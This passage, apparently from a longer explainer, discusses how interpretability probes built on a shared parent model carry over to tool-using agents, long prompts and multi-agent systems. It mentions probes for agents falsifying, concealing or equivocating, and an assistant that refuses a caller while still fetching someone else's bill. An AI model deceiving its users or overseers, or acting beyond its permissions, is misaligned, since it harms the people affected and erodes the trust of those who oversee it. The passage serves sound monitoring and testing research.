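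The models' weights and the rules of the message system still determine what the group does, but researchers would have to run many agents together to predict it.

### What a study of the parent would need to include

People who favour studying the shared model can reasonably answer most of this evidence by arguing that, with unchanged weights, the same mechanisms are at work and only their inputs differ. Several results fit this view. The cyberattack direction still responded inside very long prompts, the truth direction still worked on general questions, and the refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls although it came from chat. If researchers had studied the parent on a wider range of inputs, they could have found these limits once for everyone who uses the model.

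The reply works only if the text used to build the tools includes agent transcripts, with the tool calls and their results. *AgentDecept* (2026) comes close to this for one kind of probe. It replays complete records of tool-using agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trains separate probes for falsifying, concealing and equivocating. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so it adds invented dialogues with simulated tool results. A dictionary for a popular parent model would need the same kind of text in much larger amounts.

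It would also need long inputs, which are expensive. If each activation holds 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. Training one of the Gemini probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The redesigned probes performed nearly as well without that expense, so a better probe can sometimes remove the need for more data.

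Researchers would have to test explanations and labels in these settings too. They could check whether a feature still responds to its concept after twenty turns, and repeat the refusal experiments at the point where a model chooses a tool call. Ideally, they would build the tools on transcripts from four scaffolds and test them on a fifth, because the next customer's scaffold will be new. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that training has the same problem, since a model trained to behave well in one scaffold may still misbehave in another.

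Studying groups of agents would require transcripts from agents that read one another's messages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs whole transcripts from multi-agent training through a separate model and uses that model's dictionary features to label what the agents do. This method analyzes the agents' text, not their internals, but it would work even when the agents use different models.

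A study of the parent model can't include the phone company's billing records, its approval rules or the people who call. The engineer has to test those herself, using invented accounts and callers who ask for someone else's bill. She should score the assistant's requests to the billing system as well as its replies, because it can politely refuse a caller and still fetch the bill.
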